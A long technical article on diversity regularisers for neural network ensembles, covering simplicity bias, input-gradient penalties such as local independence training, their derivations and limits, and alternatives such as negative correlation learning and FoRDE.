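# Diversity regularisers for neural network ensembles and feature networks: how they spread reliance across features, and what that does for robustness and explanations

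## What it means for a network to rely on a feature, and why reliance concentrates

A diversity regulariser is a training penalty that makes several neural networks, or several parts of one network, depend on different features of the input. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a quantity called the loss, which normally measures only prediction error. A diversity regulariser adds a term to the loss that grows when the networks are alike in some chosen respect. The best-known form compares the networks' input gradients and increases the loss when they point the same way. Researchers hope that networks that together use more of the evidence will keep predicting well when some of it becomes unreliable, and that explanations of their predictions will be more accurate. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what "depend on a feature" means.

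### Classifiers, gradients, attributions, ensembles

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a score for each possible label. With two labels, +1 and −1, it needs only one score F(x), whose sign gives the prediction. The input numbers are pixel values for a photograph, and might be income, age and debt for a loan application. A feature is one of these input numbers or a group of them, such as the background pixels. Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of labelled examples.

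The input gradient is the vector of derivatives (∂F/∂x₁, …, ∂F/∂x_d), which gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature when the weights are held fixed. If F = 3x₁ + x₂, the input gradient is (3, 1) everywhere. In a real network, it differs from one input to the next.

An attribution assigns each feature a number for its part in a prediction. The crudest method takes the absolute value of each entry of the input gradient. Another common method multiplies each entry by the feature's value. Most heat maps that people lay over images to explain a classifier are attributions.

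An ensemble is a set of networks, called members, whose outputs are averaged into one prediction. In a plain ensemble, the members train independently from different random seeds, with no diversity penalty. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, distinguish an ensemble from a collection of networks from which a practitioner later picks one. The distinction matters because a set of networks can be good for picking one but poor for averaging.

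### Reliance is about what happens when the feature changes

Two classifiers can give the same answers but rely on different features. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calls the relation between input and label the "what" of a problem and the evidence behind a prediction the "how". Its example is a car classifier, which might use the body of the car or the highway behind it. If nearly every car in the data is on a highway, we can't tell which it uses from its accuracy on ordinary test images.

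A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature alone is altered or removed. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, turn this into a test. For a set of features S, they replace the values of S in each test example with values drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of label. S then carries no information about the label but keeps its usual distribution. If accuracy on a balanced two-label task falls to 50%, the model has no usable information apart from S. If randomising everything *except* S leaves the scores unchanged, the model is invariant to the other features.

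Accuracy can miss a model's reliance on a feature. Suppose a model takes a majority vote over three perfectly predictive features. Randomising any one of them leaves accuracy unchanged, because the other two still form a correct majority, so testing the features one at a time by accuracy shows zero reliance on each. The model's scores do change, which is a reason to examine them as well, as Shah and colleagues did.

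The input gradient is cheaper than an intervention, and a training penalty needs something cheap and differentiable. Its justification is the first-order expansion

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + δ · ∇F(x),

which Teney and colleagues use to argue that networks that agree at a training point but have different gradients there will disagree as the input moves away. The approximation holds for small δ, and removing a feature is seldom a small change. Take F(x) = tanh(10x), a curve that is flat except for a steep rise around zero. At x = 1 its slope is below one ten-millionth, yet moving x to −1 flips the output from almost +1 to almost −1. The gradient says the feature hardly matters when in fact it decides everything. The error can run the other way too: a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000x) has slopes as steep as 10 and never changes the output by more than 0.02. Gradients are a local proxy for reliance, and confident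 classifiers, whose outputs are often flat around the training data, are a bad place to trust them blindly.

### Counting the features in use

Once each feature has an attribution, its share s is the absolute value of that attribution divided by the total over all features. A simple measure of spread is the effective number of features,

N = 1 / Σ s².

Shares of (0.5, 0.5) give N = 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Shares of (0.9, 0.1) give N = 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.22, so the model nominally uses two features but for most purposes uses one. N is exactly k when k features have equal shares, and 1 when one feature has all the weight.

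The sum should include only features that predict the label, which is part of what spread of reliance means here. Otherwise, a model that relies evenly on fifty columns of noise would score 50. Raw gradients also depend on units, so recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes its gradient a thousand times smaller and changes every share. Shares computed from interventions do not change. N also depends on whether the shares are averaged over the dataset before it is computed. If a model uses x₁ alone on half the inputs and x₂ alone on the other half, N is 1 for each input and 2 for the averaged shares. Both values are correct, but the first measures spread within a single input and the second across the dataset.

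### Why one feature tends to win

Training data often contains several features that each predict the label. Teney and colleagues give the example of photographs labelled "bird" that show both a bird shape and a blue sky. If the two always occur together, nothing in the data determines which one the label refers to. A network could use both, but often it does not. One reason, according to Yunis (2026) in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, is that examples the network already classifies well produce very small gradients, so they do little to make it learn another feature. The feature the network learns fastest therefore weakens the training signal for the others.

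This pattern is called simplicity bias, and experiments by Shah and colleagues gave strong evidence for it. To rank features by simplicity, they counted the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from each feature alone. A "linear" feature has the positive examples on one side of zero and the negatives on the other. A "5-slab" feature has the classes alternating in five bands and needs four boundary pieces, while a 7-slab feature needs six.

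Their main synthetic dataset has 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the linear feature. Randomising it reduced the AUC, a measure of how well the outputs separate the classes, from 1.0 to the chance level of 0.5, while randomising the other 49 together left the AUC at 1.0 and the distribution of outputs unchanged. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks had enough capacity to use the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy from them once the linear feature was removed.

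An image version stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used the digit, and changing the photograph did not change their predictions, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% on the photographs alone.

More surprisingly, networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could support only 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab feature still supported 100%. They searched over 180 training settings per network, and the best networks still relied on the noisy feature alone and scored about 95%. So the bias can reduce accuracy on ordinary test data as well as under a distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data.

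The obvious remedies did poorly. Weight decay, dropout at the low rates tested (up to 10%), and the optimisers Adam and RMSProp made no difference on the synthetic data. Plain ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks stayed at 75% accuracy on a noisier version of the task, the most the linear feature alone allows, because every member had learned the same boundary and made the same mistakes. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to provoke errors, made networks use several simple features when several were available, but never the complex ones. When the training required more robustness than the simple features could provide, accuracy fell to chance.

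In the same paper, however, different random seeds led to reliance on different features when the data had only 5-slab features, which are all equally simple. Ensembles of 5 and 10 networks improved accuracy on this data by roughly 15% and 20%. A plain ensemble is therefore a serious alternative to any diversity penalty when no feature is much easier to learn than the rest.

### What later work confirmed and what it changed

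Later studies have also found the basic effect. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that the earlier evidence came from semi-synthetic data, where defining a feature is easy, and set out to establish the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. Teney and colleagues found the same bias in collages of four image blocks. Yunis repeated the digit-and-photograph test in 2026 and found that an ordinary network again used only the digit, and that the newer optimiser Muon did not help.

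Yunis then retrained the network in rounds, each time blocking the weight directions that had mattered most in earlier rounds. In late rounds, swapping the photograph's class produced error rates above 70%, so those networks did rely on the photograph. On larger image classifiers, however, the same method produced members about as similar to one another as the members of a plain ensemble. Yunis suspects that these members had relearned the old features in rearranged form.

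The role of the optimiser is less settled than it looked in 2020. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) finds that Adam learns richer features than SGD, and proves a case of this for two-layer networks on clustered data, where gradient descent learns a linear rule and Adam learns a curved one closer to the optimum. Shah and colleagues had seen no benefit from Adam. The conflict is probably due to the datasets, since a linear rule was already perfect in Shah's main experiments but is not the best available on the clustered data. It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from the optimiser. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts findings that networks with random, untrained weights already favour simple functions because of activation functions such as ReLU.

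The most useful revision concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A model p costs L(p) bits to describe, plus D(p) extra bits per training label for its imperfect predictions, so on N examples its total is L(p) + N·D(p). Setting the totals for a simple and a complex feature equal gives the crossover

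N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

If the complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, using it shortens the total description only after 10,000 examples. If both features predict equally well, as in Shah's main experiments, the complex one saves nothing per label and no amount of data is enough. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on digits carrying a colour and a watermark, measuring reliance by shuffling one feature at a time. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.976, though the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. In one case, reliance on the digit's shape rose with more data, then shifted to the watermark, which was more predictive but would not transfer to new settings. The evidence is semi-synthetic, and the theory assumes that different models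 share no features.

Researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the probability that it agrees with the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. It then lists competing accounts of simplicity: few boundary pieces, low frequency, ease of decoding before training, and low algorithmic complexity. Shah's ranking is one choice among these. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews work that credits simplicity bias with much of networks' ability to generalise, so a penalty that pushes against the bias may weaken that ability.

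### Three goals that come apart

People may use a diversity penalty to make members differ from one another, to spread the combined model's reliance across features, or to make explanations faithful or stable. An explanation is faithful if it correctly says what the model's output depends on, and stable if it changes little under retraining or small changes to the input. Making the members differ does not necessarily achieve the other goals.

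Diversity among members does not guarantee that an ensemble relies on many features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both equal the label, +1 or −1, on all training data, and that member A computes 9x₁ while member B computes x₂. Both members are always right, and their input gradients, (9, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, so a penalty on aligned gradients has no alignment to reduce. Their average is (9x₁ + x₂)/2, which gives the features shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an effective number of features of 1.22. The sign of this average always matches x₁, because A's output is nine times as large as B's in magnitude. The ensemble's decisions therefore depend only on x₁, and randomising x₁ lowers accuracy to 50%, while randomising x₂ leaves it unchanged.

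An ensemble can also spread its reliance across features when its members are identical. If two members each compute (x₁ + x₂)/2, their average has an effective number of exactly 2. Which arrangement is better depends on how the features behave in use. If x₁ turns to noise, this evenly spread model ties half the time and gets about 75% right when coin flips break the ties. Member B would still get everything right, but someone would have to know to select it.

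To explain the ensemble, a practitioner might rescale each member's attribution to sum to one, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1), and report the average, (0.5, 0.5). That explanation is unfaithful because the ensemble's shares are (0.9, 0.1), and only an intervention on the ensemble itself would expose the error. The attribution (1, 0) for member A alone is faithful, even though A has no spread. If the two features are equally simple, retraining A from another seed may lead it to use x₂ instead, and the faithful explanation would then be (0, 1). A method that always reported (0.5, 0.5) would be stable but wrong about A both before and after retraining.

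## The penalty on aligned input gradients

The idea of training with input gradients came from research on explanations. If the input gradient shows what a network's output depends on, penalising it should change what the network depends on. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used such a penalty to steer a network away from evidence that a person had marked as irrelevant. They also used it to look for alternative networks when nobody had marked anything, and the diversity penalty originated in that search.

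### Find another explanation

The marks form a table A with one row per training example and one column per feature. An entry A_nd = 1 means that feature d should not matter for example n, and all other entries are 0. The training loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

p_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k on example n, y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and the θᵢ are the weights. The first sum is the ordinary prediction loss, the middle sum penalises non-zero gradients at marked entries, and the last is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size, and found that being off by a factor of ten did little harm. They shrank gradients in irrelevant places because they could not say how large gradients should be in relevant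 ones.

When there are no marks to start from, the method first trains a network with A = 0, then marks every gradient entry at least 0.67 times as large as the largest entry for the same example. This cutoff usually marked 2–5% of the entries. The method then trains a new network with a penalty on the marked entries, adds that network's largest entries to the marks, and repeats until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. Ross and colleagues called this "find another explanation" and intended for a domain expert to inspect the resulting networks and choose one.

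They tried it on artificial five-by-five-pixel images in which either of two rules gives the label. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour; in the other class, neither is true. Ordinary training learned the corner rule with every random seed. The second network in the search, trained with the corners marked, learned the top-row rule. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy because no rule remained.

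In a version of MNIST, each image contained a grey square whose shade indicated the digit during training but was random at test time. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test set, compared with 96% for the same design on unaltered digits. One round of the search brought accuracy back to 96%, although the method was given no information about the squares. But some of the later networks relied on the squares again. On newsgroup posts, the influential words changed from round to round, and test accuracy was unstable.

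A mask forbids only the inputs that earlier networks used most, so the next network can often satisfy it by switching to inputs very close by. Teney and colleagues ran into this when they first trained their own networks one after another. On image collages, each new network used another pixel of the same digit instead of a different part of the picture. They also report that the 2017 authors told them privately that sequential training "doesn't work in most cases". The successes above come from small datasets with few rules to find.

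The remedy was to train the networks together and compare their gradients directly. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), included a simultaneous version of the search. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) replaced the mask with a penalty on the squared cosine between members' gradients. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) turned that penalty into an ensemble method called local independence training. Teney and colleagues developed a closely related method independently and discovered the earlier papers after writing their own. Other researchers misaligned gradients to make ensembles harder to attack, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews their work.

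### Deriving local independence

Many older ensemble methods reward members for making different predictions on the training data, where every member should be right. According to the notes published with the code for *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, correct members will have correlated predictions on that data, but their errors on new data need not be correlated. When *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) rewarded disagreement between language models' predictions, higher member loss offset 93–106% of the added disagreement.

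Local independence training leaves the predictions at the training points alone and compares how they *change* as the input moves away. Take two members with scores F and G. They are locally independent at x if a tiny step in the direction that raises G fastest leaves F unchanged. Suppose the step has length r. The direction of fastest increase is ∇G/‖∇G‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, so the first-order expansion gives

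F(x + r∇G/‖∇G‖) − F(x) ≈ r (∇F · ∇G)/‖∇G‖ = r ‖∇F‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. As long as ∇F is not zero, the change vanishes only when the gradients are at right angles. Ross and colleagues write the step as ε∇G, without fixing its length, and so arrive at ε ∇F · ∇G. They then divide by the lengths of both gradients, which leaves cos θ, and say that this helped in practice. The expansion also saves a lot of computing. Without it, each training step would need an inner search for the nearby point where G is largest, much as adversarial training searches for the most damaging input.

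The same cosine comes out of a statistical argument, which explains the word "independence". Add a small random vector ε to the input, with each entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². To first order, the two outputs change by

ΔF ≈ ∇F · ε and ΔG ≈ ∇G · ε.

Both changes have mean 0, and their variances are σ²‖∇F‖² and σ²‖∇G‖². For the covariance, multiply out the two sums. The average of εᵢεⱼ is σ² when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the matching terms survive:

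Cov(ΔF, ΔG) ≈ σ² ∇F · ∇G.

Dividing by the two standard deviations cancels σ² and gives the correlation,

ρ = (∇F · ∇G)/(‖∇F‖ ‖∇G‖) = cos θ.

The cosine between two members' input gradients is the correlation between their responses, ΔF and ΔG, to tiny random noise. Here, unlike in general, zero correlation implies independence, because ΔF and ΔG are weighted sums of the same normal variables and are therefore jointly normal.

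Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. It equals the entropy of each quantity on its own, added up, minus the entropy of the pair. A normal variable X has entropy ½ ln(2πe Var X), and a normal pair has entropy ½ ln((2πe)² Var X · Var Y · (1 − ρ²)). After subtraction everything cancels except

I(ΔF; ΔG) = −½ ln(1 − cos²θ).

The mutual information is 0.005 nats (natural-log units) at a cosine of 0.1, 0.14 at 0.5 and 0.83 at 0.9. It is infinite when the gradients point in exactly the same direction, because one output then determines the other. For small cosines the formula is close to ½cos²θ, so a penalty on the squared cosine is nearly a penalty on mutual information once the members are close to independent. Near perfect alignment, mutual information grows without limit, while the squared cosine never exceeds 1. This bound is useful at the start of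 training, when members may be almost identical and an infinite penalty would be unusable.

The argument assumes noise of the same size in every direction of the input space, including directions in which real inputs never vary. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, so two ensemble members can be locally independent at every training point and still fail together when a feature disappears.

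### The two losses

The full loss for local independence training of members F₁, …, F_M is

L = Σₘ E[−log p(y | Fₘ(x))] + λ Σ_{l≠m} E[cos²(∇Fₘ(x), ∇F_l(x))],

where E is the average over the training data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum trains each member to predict well by itself. The second compares every pair of members at every input, and it needs no labels.

Some details appear only in the code. The code adds 0.000001 to the denominator of the squared cosine to avoid division by zero. It counts each pair once, whereas the formula, read literally, counts each pair twice, so a given λ has half the effect in the code. It uses the gradient of the log-odds when there are two labels and the gradient of the prediction loss when there are more.

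The loss of Teney and colleagues has the same shape but uses a plain dot product:

L = Σᵢ R(gᵢ ∘ f) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ).

R is the ordinary prediction loss over the training set. The members share a feature extractor f, which turns training input xₖ into hₖ = f(xₖ), and each member adds its own small classifier gᵢ. The penalty uses the gradient of each member's top predicted score with respect to hₖ. In the collage experiments, f does nothing, so hₖ is the image itself and members can divide its regions between them. In the experiments on photographs, f is a large pretrained network whose outputs no longer record position. These members differ in which of the extractor's channels they use, and no penalty can make them use information the extractor has discarded. For those experiments, Teney and colleagues multiplied each gradient entry by the value of its channel, which worked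 clearly better than using the gradient alone.

The squared cosine is lowest, at 0, when gradients are orthogonal. It treats opposed gradients, with a cosine of −1, as no better than identical ones. This fits the statistical argument, since a member that always moves opposite to another is perfectly predictable from it. The dot product goes on falling past the right angle, and it also depends on how long the gradients are. An identity shows what it rewards when summed over all pairs:

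Σ_{i≠j} ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ = ‖Σᵢ ∇gᵢ‖² − Σᵢ ‖∇gᵢ‖².

The loss falls when the gradient of the summed ensemble gets shorter and when the members' own gradients get longer. If half the members are copies of one function and the other half are copies of a second function with exactly the opposite gradient, the first term is zero even though the ensemble contains only two distinct functions. The squared cosine would penalise every pair there.

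While the gradients still point the same way, a member can also reduce the dot product by becoming more confident, which shrinks its gradient. Suppose two members each have log-odds of 5 on some example, which is a probability of 0.993. If both double their log-odds everywhere, they use the same features and make the same decisions as before. But the probability curve is much flatter at log-odds of 10, so the dot product of the probability gradients falls by a factor of more than 5,000. The cosine doesn't change. With two labels, the cosine is the same whether it uses probabilities or log-odds, because a member's probability gradient and log-odds gradient always have the same direction.

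Teney and colleagues tried cosine distances and found no improvement over the dot product, although the reasoning above seems to favour the squared cosine. None of the gradient normalisations they tried worked either. They acknowledge that their penalty can also shorten gradients and that this helps, but shorter gradients do not account for the whole benefit. In one test, they chose the ensemble member that did best on art images and used it to detect horses and people in a different photograph collection. The AUC was 74.6 without a penalty, 74.1 with a penalty on gradient length alone and 79.7 with the dot product.

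Ross and colleagues found normalising useful when training complete small networks on tables of measurements. Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 small classifiers at once on images or image features, mostly to keep the best one, so a few bad ones did no harm. Both findings may be right in their own settings, but nobody has run a direct comparison to check.

### Two identical features

A small example shows what the penalty achieves and what depends on the rest of the loss. Suppose two features are identical in all the training data, x₁ = x₂, and the target equals their common value. Each ensemble member is a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so it fits the training data perfectly whenever its weights sum to 1. Its input gradient is (w₁, w₂).

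Members (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data and are orthogonal. The same is true of (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3), whose dot product is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. In general, any two members that fit the data can be written as (½ + a, ½ − a) and (½ + b, ½ − b). Their dot product is ½ + 2ab, so the penalty is zero whenever ab = −¼. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, and in nearly all of them both members use both features.

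Weight decay breaks the tie by favouring the pair with the smallest sum of squared weights across both members. That sum is 1 + 2(a² + b²). Given ab = −¼, it is smallest when a = ½ and b = −½ or the reverse. These values give the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a total of 2, whereas (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) total about 5.6. With a finite penalty, the members stop slightly short of full separation. If λ is a hundred times the strength of the weight decay, and the penalty counts the pair once, they settle near (0.995, 0.005) and (0.005, 0.995).

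The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½). A single model with weight decay and no diversity penalty also reaches (½, ½), because that is the shortest vector whose entries sum to 1. Both the combined model and the single model therefore have an effective number of features of 2, so the penalty has not increased the spread. It has produced two models that each rely on one feature, which is useful only to someone who will choose between them.

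Without weight decay, the penalty can give a worse result than using no penalty. For example, the average of (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) is (7/6, −1/6), which has shares of 7/8 and 1/8 and an effective number of features of 1.28.

Whether two members are orthogonal can also depend on the units of the features. If a change of units doubles the values of x₁, every weight on x₁ must halve to keep the predictions the same. The pair (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) then becomes (1, −1) and (1/6, 2/3), which has a cosine of about −0.51 and is no longer orthogonal. The pair that divides the features stays orthogonal in any units. Ross and colleagues recommend standardising the features before training, which removes the arbitrary choice of units but does not by itself favour the divided pair.

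With the dot product in place of the squared cosine, the example has no sensible solution. Members (10, −9) and (−9, 10) also fit the data, and their dot product is −180, with more extreme pairs scoring even lower. If λ is less than twice the strength of the weight decay, again counting the pair once, the best solution is two identical members at (½, ½). If it is more than twice, the members' weights grow without limit. Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, and a member such as (10, −9) multiplies any small difference between x₁ and x₂ roughly tenfold, so its prediction loss would rise and stop the growth. The dot product relies on this kind of limit because, unlike the squared cosine, it has no lower bound.

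All the training data lies on the line x₁ = x₂, where the two members, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give identical outputs. The penalty can separate them only because input gradients also measure how the output changes off the line, where there is no training data. In this example, that is the right thing to measure. In a photograph, most directions away from the data are meaningless speckle, and the members' gradients could become orthogonal in those directions while the members rely on the same object. The relearned features that Yunis suspected may be a related case, since weight vectors can also be orthogonal and hold much the same information.

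### Tests with known rules

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez began with pairs of functions of two variables, which make it easy to see what local independence does and does not capture. The functions u and u², with u spread evenly between −1 and 1, have an ordinary correlation of zero. Yet their gradients, (1, 0) and (2u, 0), lie along the same line everywhere except at u = 0, so the squared cosine between them is 1, correctly reflecting that both functions depend on u. The functions u and v, on data where u always equals v, have an ordinary correlation of 1 but a squared cosine of 0.

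The pair u² − v² and 2uv is a harder case. Their gradients are (2u, −2v) and (2v, 2u), whose dot product is 4uv − 4uv = 0 at every point. The functions are therefore locally independent everywhere, even though each depends on both variables, and depends on them equally over a symmetric dataset. Orthogonal gradients mean that two members respond to different directions at a given input, but only intervening on the features can reliably show whether the members use different features.

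The other 2018 experiment used eight-dimensional inputs and four rules, any one of which was enough to predict the label. Ordinary models learned mixtures of the rules, while ensemble members trained with the penalty recovered the individual rules.

The penalty did not guarantee this outcome. Four gradients can be orthogonal in eight dimensions in infinitely many ways, and most of these mix the rules as thoroughly as (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) mix the two features above. Something else in the training must have favoured a solution that separates the rules. Weight decay would favour it in the linear case, and a bias towards simple functions might in a network.

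Ross, Pan and colleagues later built two-dimensional datasets with gaps that contained no training points, so two classifiers could agree on all the training data and disagree completely inside the gaps. Networks trained from different random seeds learned essentially the same boundary, while members trained with the squared-cosine penalty learned clearly different ones, even when λ was very small. A weak penalty is enough here because the members can satisfy it and still fit the training data almost as well. At larger λ the boundaries became orthogonal, but accuracy fell slightly on one of the datasets. On benchmark and hospital data, the method helped mainly when there were few training examples or the test data differed from the training data.

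Ordinary models mixed the four rules, which seems to conflict with simplicity bias. The outcome probably depends on how much the rules differ in difficulty. If they are about equally easy, weight decay favours using all of them, as it favoured (½, ½). If one is much easier, the model relies on that one. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez saw both outcomes in their five-by-five images, where ordinary training always produced a model that used the corner rule, but a wide range of intermediate mask settings produced a hybrid of the two rules.

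The penalty's effect on the combined model depends on what ordinary training does. If ordinary training already mixes the rules, the penalty separates them into different members, and the average may be no more spread across features than before. If ordinary training fixes on one rule, the penalty can bring neglected features into the ensemble. This second case applies to the collages of Teney and colleagues, where unpenalised networks used only the digit. In each of five runs with the penalty, a collection of 32 networks included some that used each of the four blocks. More of them used the easy blocks than the hard ones, so the collection's reliance was still far from evenly spread.

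### Maximal sets and simpler models

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez aim to find as many accurate models as the data allow, all locally independent of one another. They call these models a maximal set and claim that its members tend to be simpler than the model that ordinary training produces.

The reasoning can be put as a proof by contradiction. Suppose the set is as large as possible, and one member is a mixture of two rules, ½(r₁ + r₂). Suppose also that each rule is accurate by itself, that their gradients are orthogonal, and that no other member uses the features involved. Replacing the mixture with r₁ and r₂ would add a member and keep the set accurate and independent, so the original set was not as large as possible. Teney and colleagues conclude that no member of a maximal set can be broken down further into locally independent functions.

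The argument rules out only mixtures that split into parts independent of the other members. In the example with two identical features, (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) are both mixtures, yet they form a set of the largest possible size, because a plane has room for only two orthogonal directions. The mixture (2, −1) does split into parts that use one feature each, but the other member uses both features, so the parts would not be independent of it. Counting members therefore cannot distinguish this pair from (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the claim of simplicity also depends on weight decay or the network's own biases. The eight-dimensional experiment shows that these can lead to simple members, but not how often they do.

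It is also hard to know how many members to train. With D input features, at most D non-zero gradients can be mutually orthogonal at any point, and data that fully determines the decision boundary allows only one accurate model. The gap datasets were built to support exactly two accurate models, but for real data the number is generally unknown. Two members trained on data with four rules can each learn a mixture of two rules and still be perfectly independent of each other. Teney and colleagues warn that if too many members are trained, several may each implement a fragment of one good solution, and that nothing guarantees the fragments will correspond to meaningful or causal features.

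Whether the penalty produces simpler or more complex models depends on what an ordinary network learns by default. In the eight-dimensional data, the default is a mixture of rules, so a member that uses one rule is simpler. Teney and colleagues claim that the penalty produces more complex models, but they start from a different default. In the collages, an ordinary network uses the simplest single feature available, so every member that departs from it must use something harder. A practitioner can find out which to expect by running a randomisation test on one ordinary network before training an ensemble.

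## Other ways to make ensemble members differ

The squared-cosine penalty compares members by their input gradients. Other penalties compare the members' weights, hidden features or predictions, and each makes the members differ in a different way. Comparing weights or predictions on the training data has helped least, although these are the obvious things to compare, and the reasons explain much of the design of the other methods.

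### Weights and training predictions

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. If two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. A penalty on similar weights can therefore push the members' weights far apart without changing any of their predictions.

Comparing predictions on the training inputs avoids this problem, but pushing those predictions apart conflicts with the labels, which every member should match. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, tested both approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with ten networks per ensemble. Accuracy was 81.8% for plain ensembles, 81.7% with a penalty that pushed weights apart, and 80.1% with one that pushed predictions on the training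 inputs apart. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021), which proposed both penalties, claims better accuracy than plain ensembles, but Trinh and colleagues cite it as evidence that pushing weights apart does not help.

Negative correlation learning, which dates from the 1990s, also compares training predictions. For a numerical target y and members with outputs F₁, …, F_M and mean output F̄, its loss can be written as

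L = (1/M) Σᵢ (Fᵢ − y)² − λ (1/M) Σᵢ (Fᵢ − F̄)².

The second term rewards members for departing from their mean. Suppose two networks are flexible enough to fit y exactly. Moving their predictions from y to y + d and y − d changes the loss from 0 to (1 − λ)d². If λ is below 1, this increases the loss, so the best solution has no disagreement on the training data. At λ = 1, the loss is the squared error of the average, so members can be individually wrong as long as their errors cancel. This is consistent with *DICE* (Rame and Cord, 2021), which reports that such penalties have not significantly improved accuracy in deep learning because they force strong members to disagree about a target they should all predict.

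Adaptive diversity promoting, a later method, avoids much of the conflict by diversifying only the probabilities that members give to classes other than their top choice. In Rame and Cord's experiments on CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a four-member ensemble from 76.7% to 77.2%. Members also have more room to differ when people disagree about the labels. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) tests a term that can preserve or suppress disagreement, and finds that the better choice depends on how the annotators disagree.

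### First-order Repulsive Deep Ensembles

Trinh and colleagues also made members repel each other, but did so by pushing their input gradients apart, in a method called First-order Repulsive Deep Ensembles (FoRDE). A function's gradients determine it up to an added constant, so members with different gradients must be different functions. Like the squared-cosine penalty, FoRDE lets members give the same correct answers at the training points.

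The method comes from Bayesian statistics. Instead of looking for one best set of weights θ, a Bayesian considers the posterior p(θ|D), which is the probability of each set of weights given the data D, and averages predictions over it. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network. Particle-based inference approximates it with M networks, called particles, and moves them until their distribution ρ resembles the posterior π. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

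KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[log ρ(θ) − log π(θ)].

For a particle at θ, the direction that reduces this mismatch fastest is

∇log π(θ) − ∇log ρ(θ).

The first part pulls the particle towards weights that explain the data, and the second pushes it away from regions already crowded with particles. Since ρ has no known formula, the method estimates the crowding at θ by adding up a similarity score k, called a kernel, between θ and every particle. The update for member i becomes

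θᵢ ← θᵢ + η [∇log p(θᵢ|D) − Σⱼ ∇k(θᵢ, θⱼ) / Σⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ)],

where η is the step size and the gradients are with respect to θᵢ. Without the second term, the networks train independently and form a plain ensemble.

FoRDE's kernel is an average over the training examples of

κ(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s′) / 2h).

Here s and s′ are two members' input gradients for the correct class, each divided by its length so that, as with the cosine, a member's confidence doesn't affect the comparison. The matrix Σ sets how much each direction of the input space counts, and h sets the overall scale.

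If all directions count equally, the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is now the angle between them, so the kernel becomes exp(−(1 − cos θ)/h). The kernel keeps falling until the gradients point in opposite directions, whereas the squared cosine is lowest when they are at right angles. This difference matters most in small ensembles. Two unit vectors are furthest apart when they are opposed, but ten spaced as widely as possible have pairwise cosines of −1/9, which is close to orthogonal. The scale h also adapts during training so that a pair at the median distance always has a similarity of 1/M. How strongly a pair is pushed apart therefore depends on how close it is compared with the other pairs.

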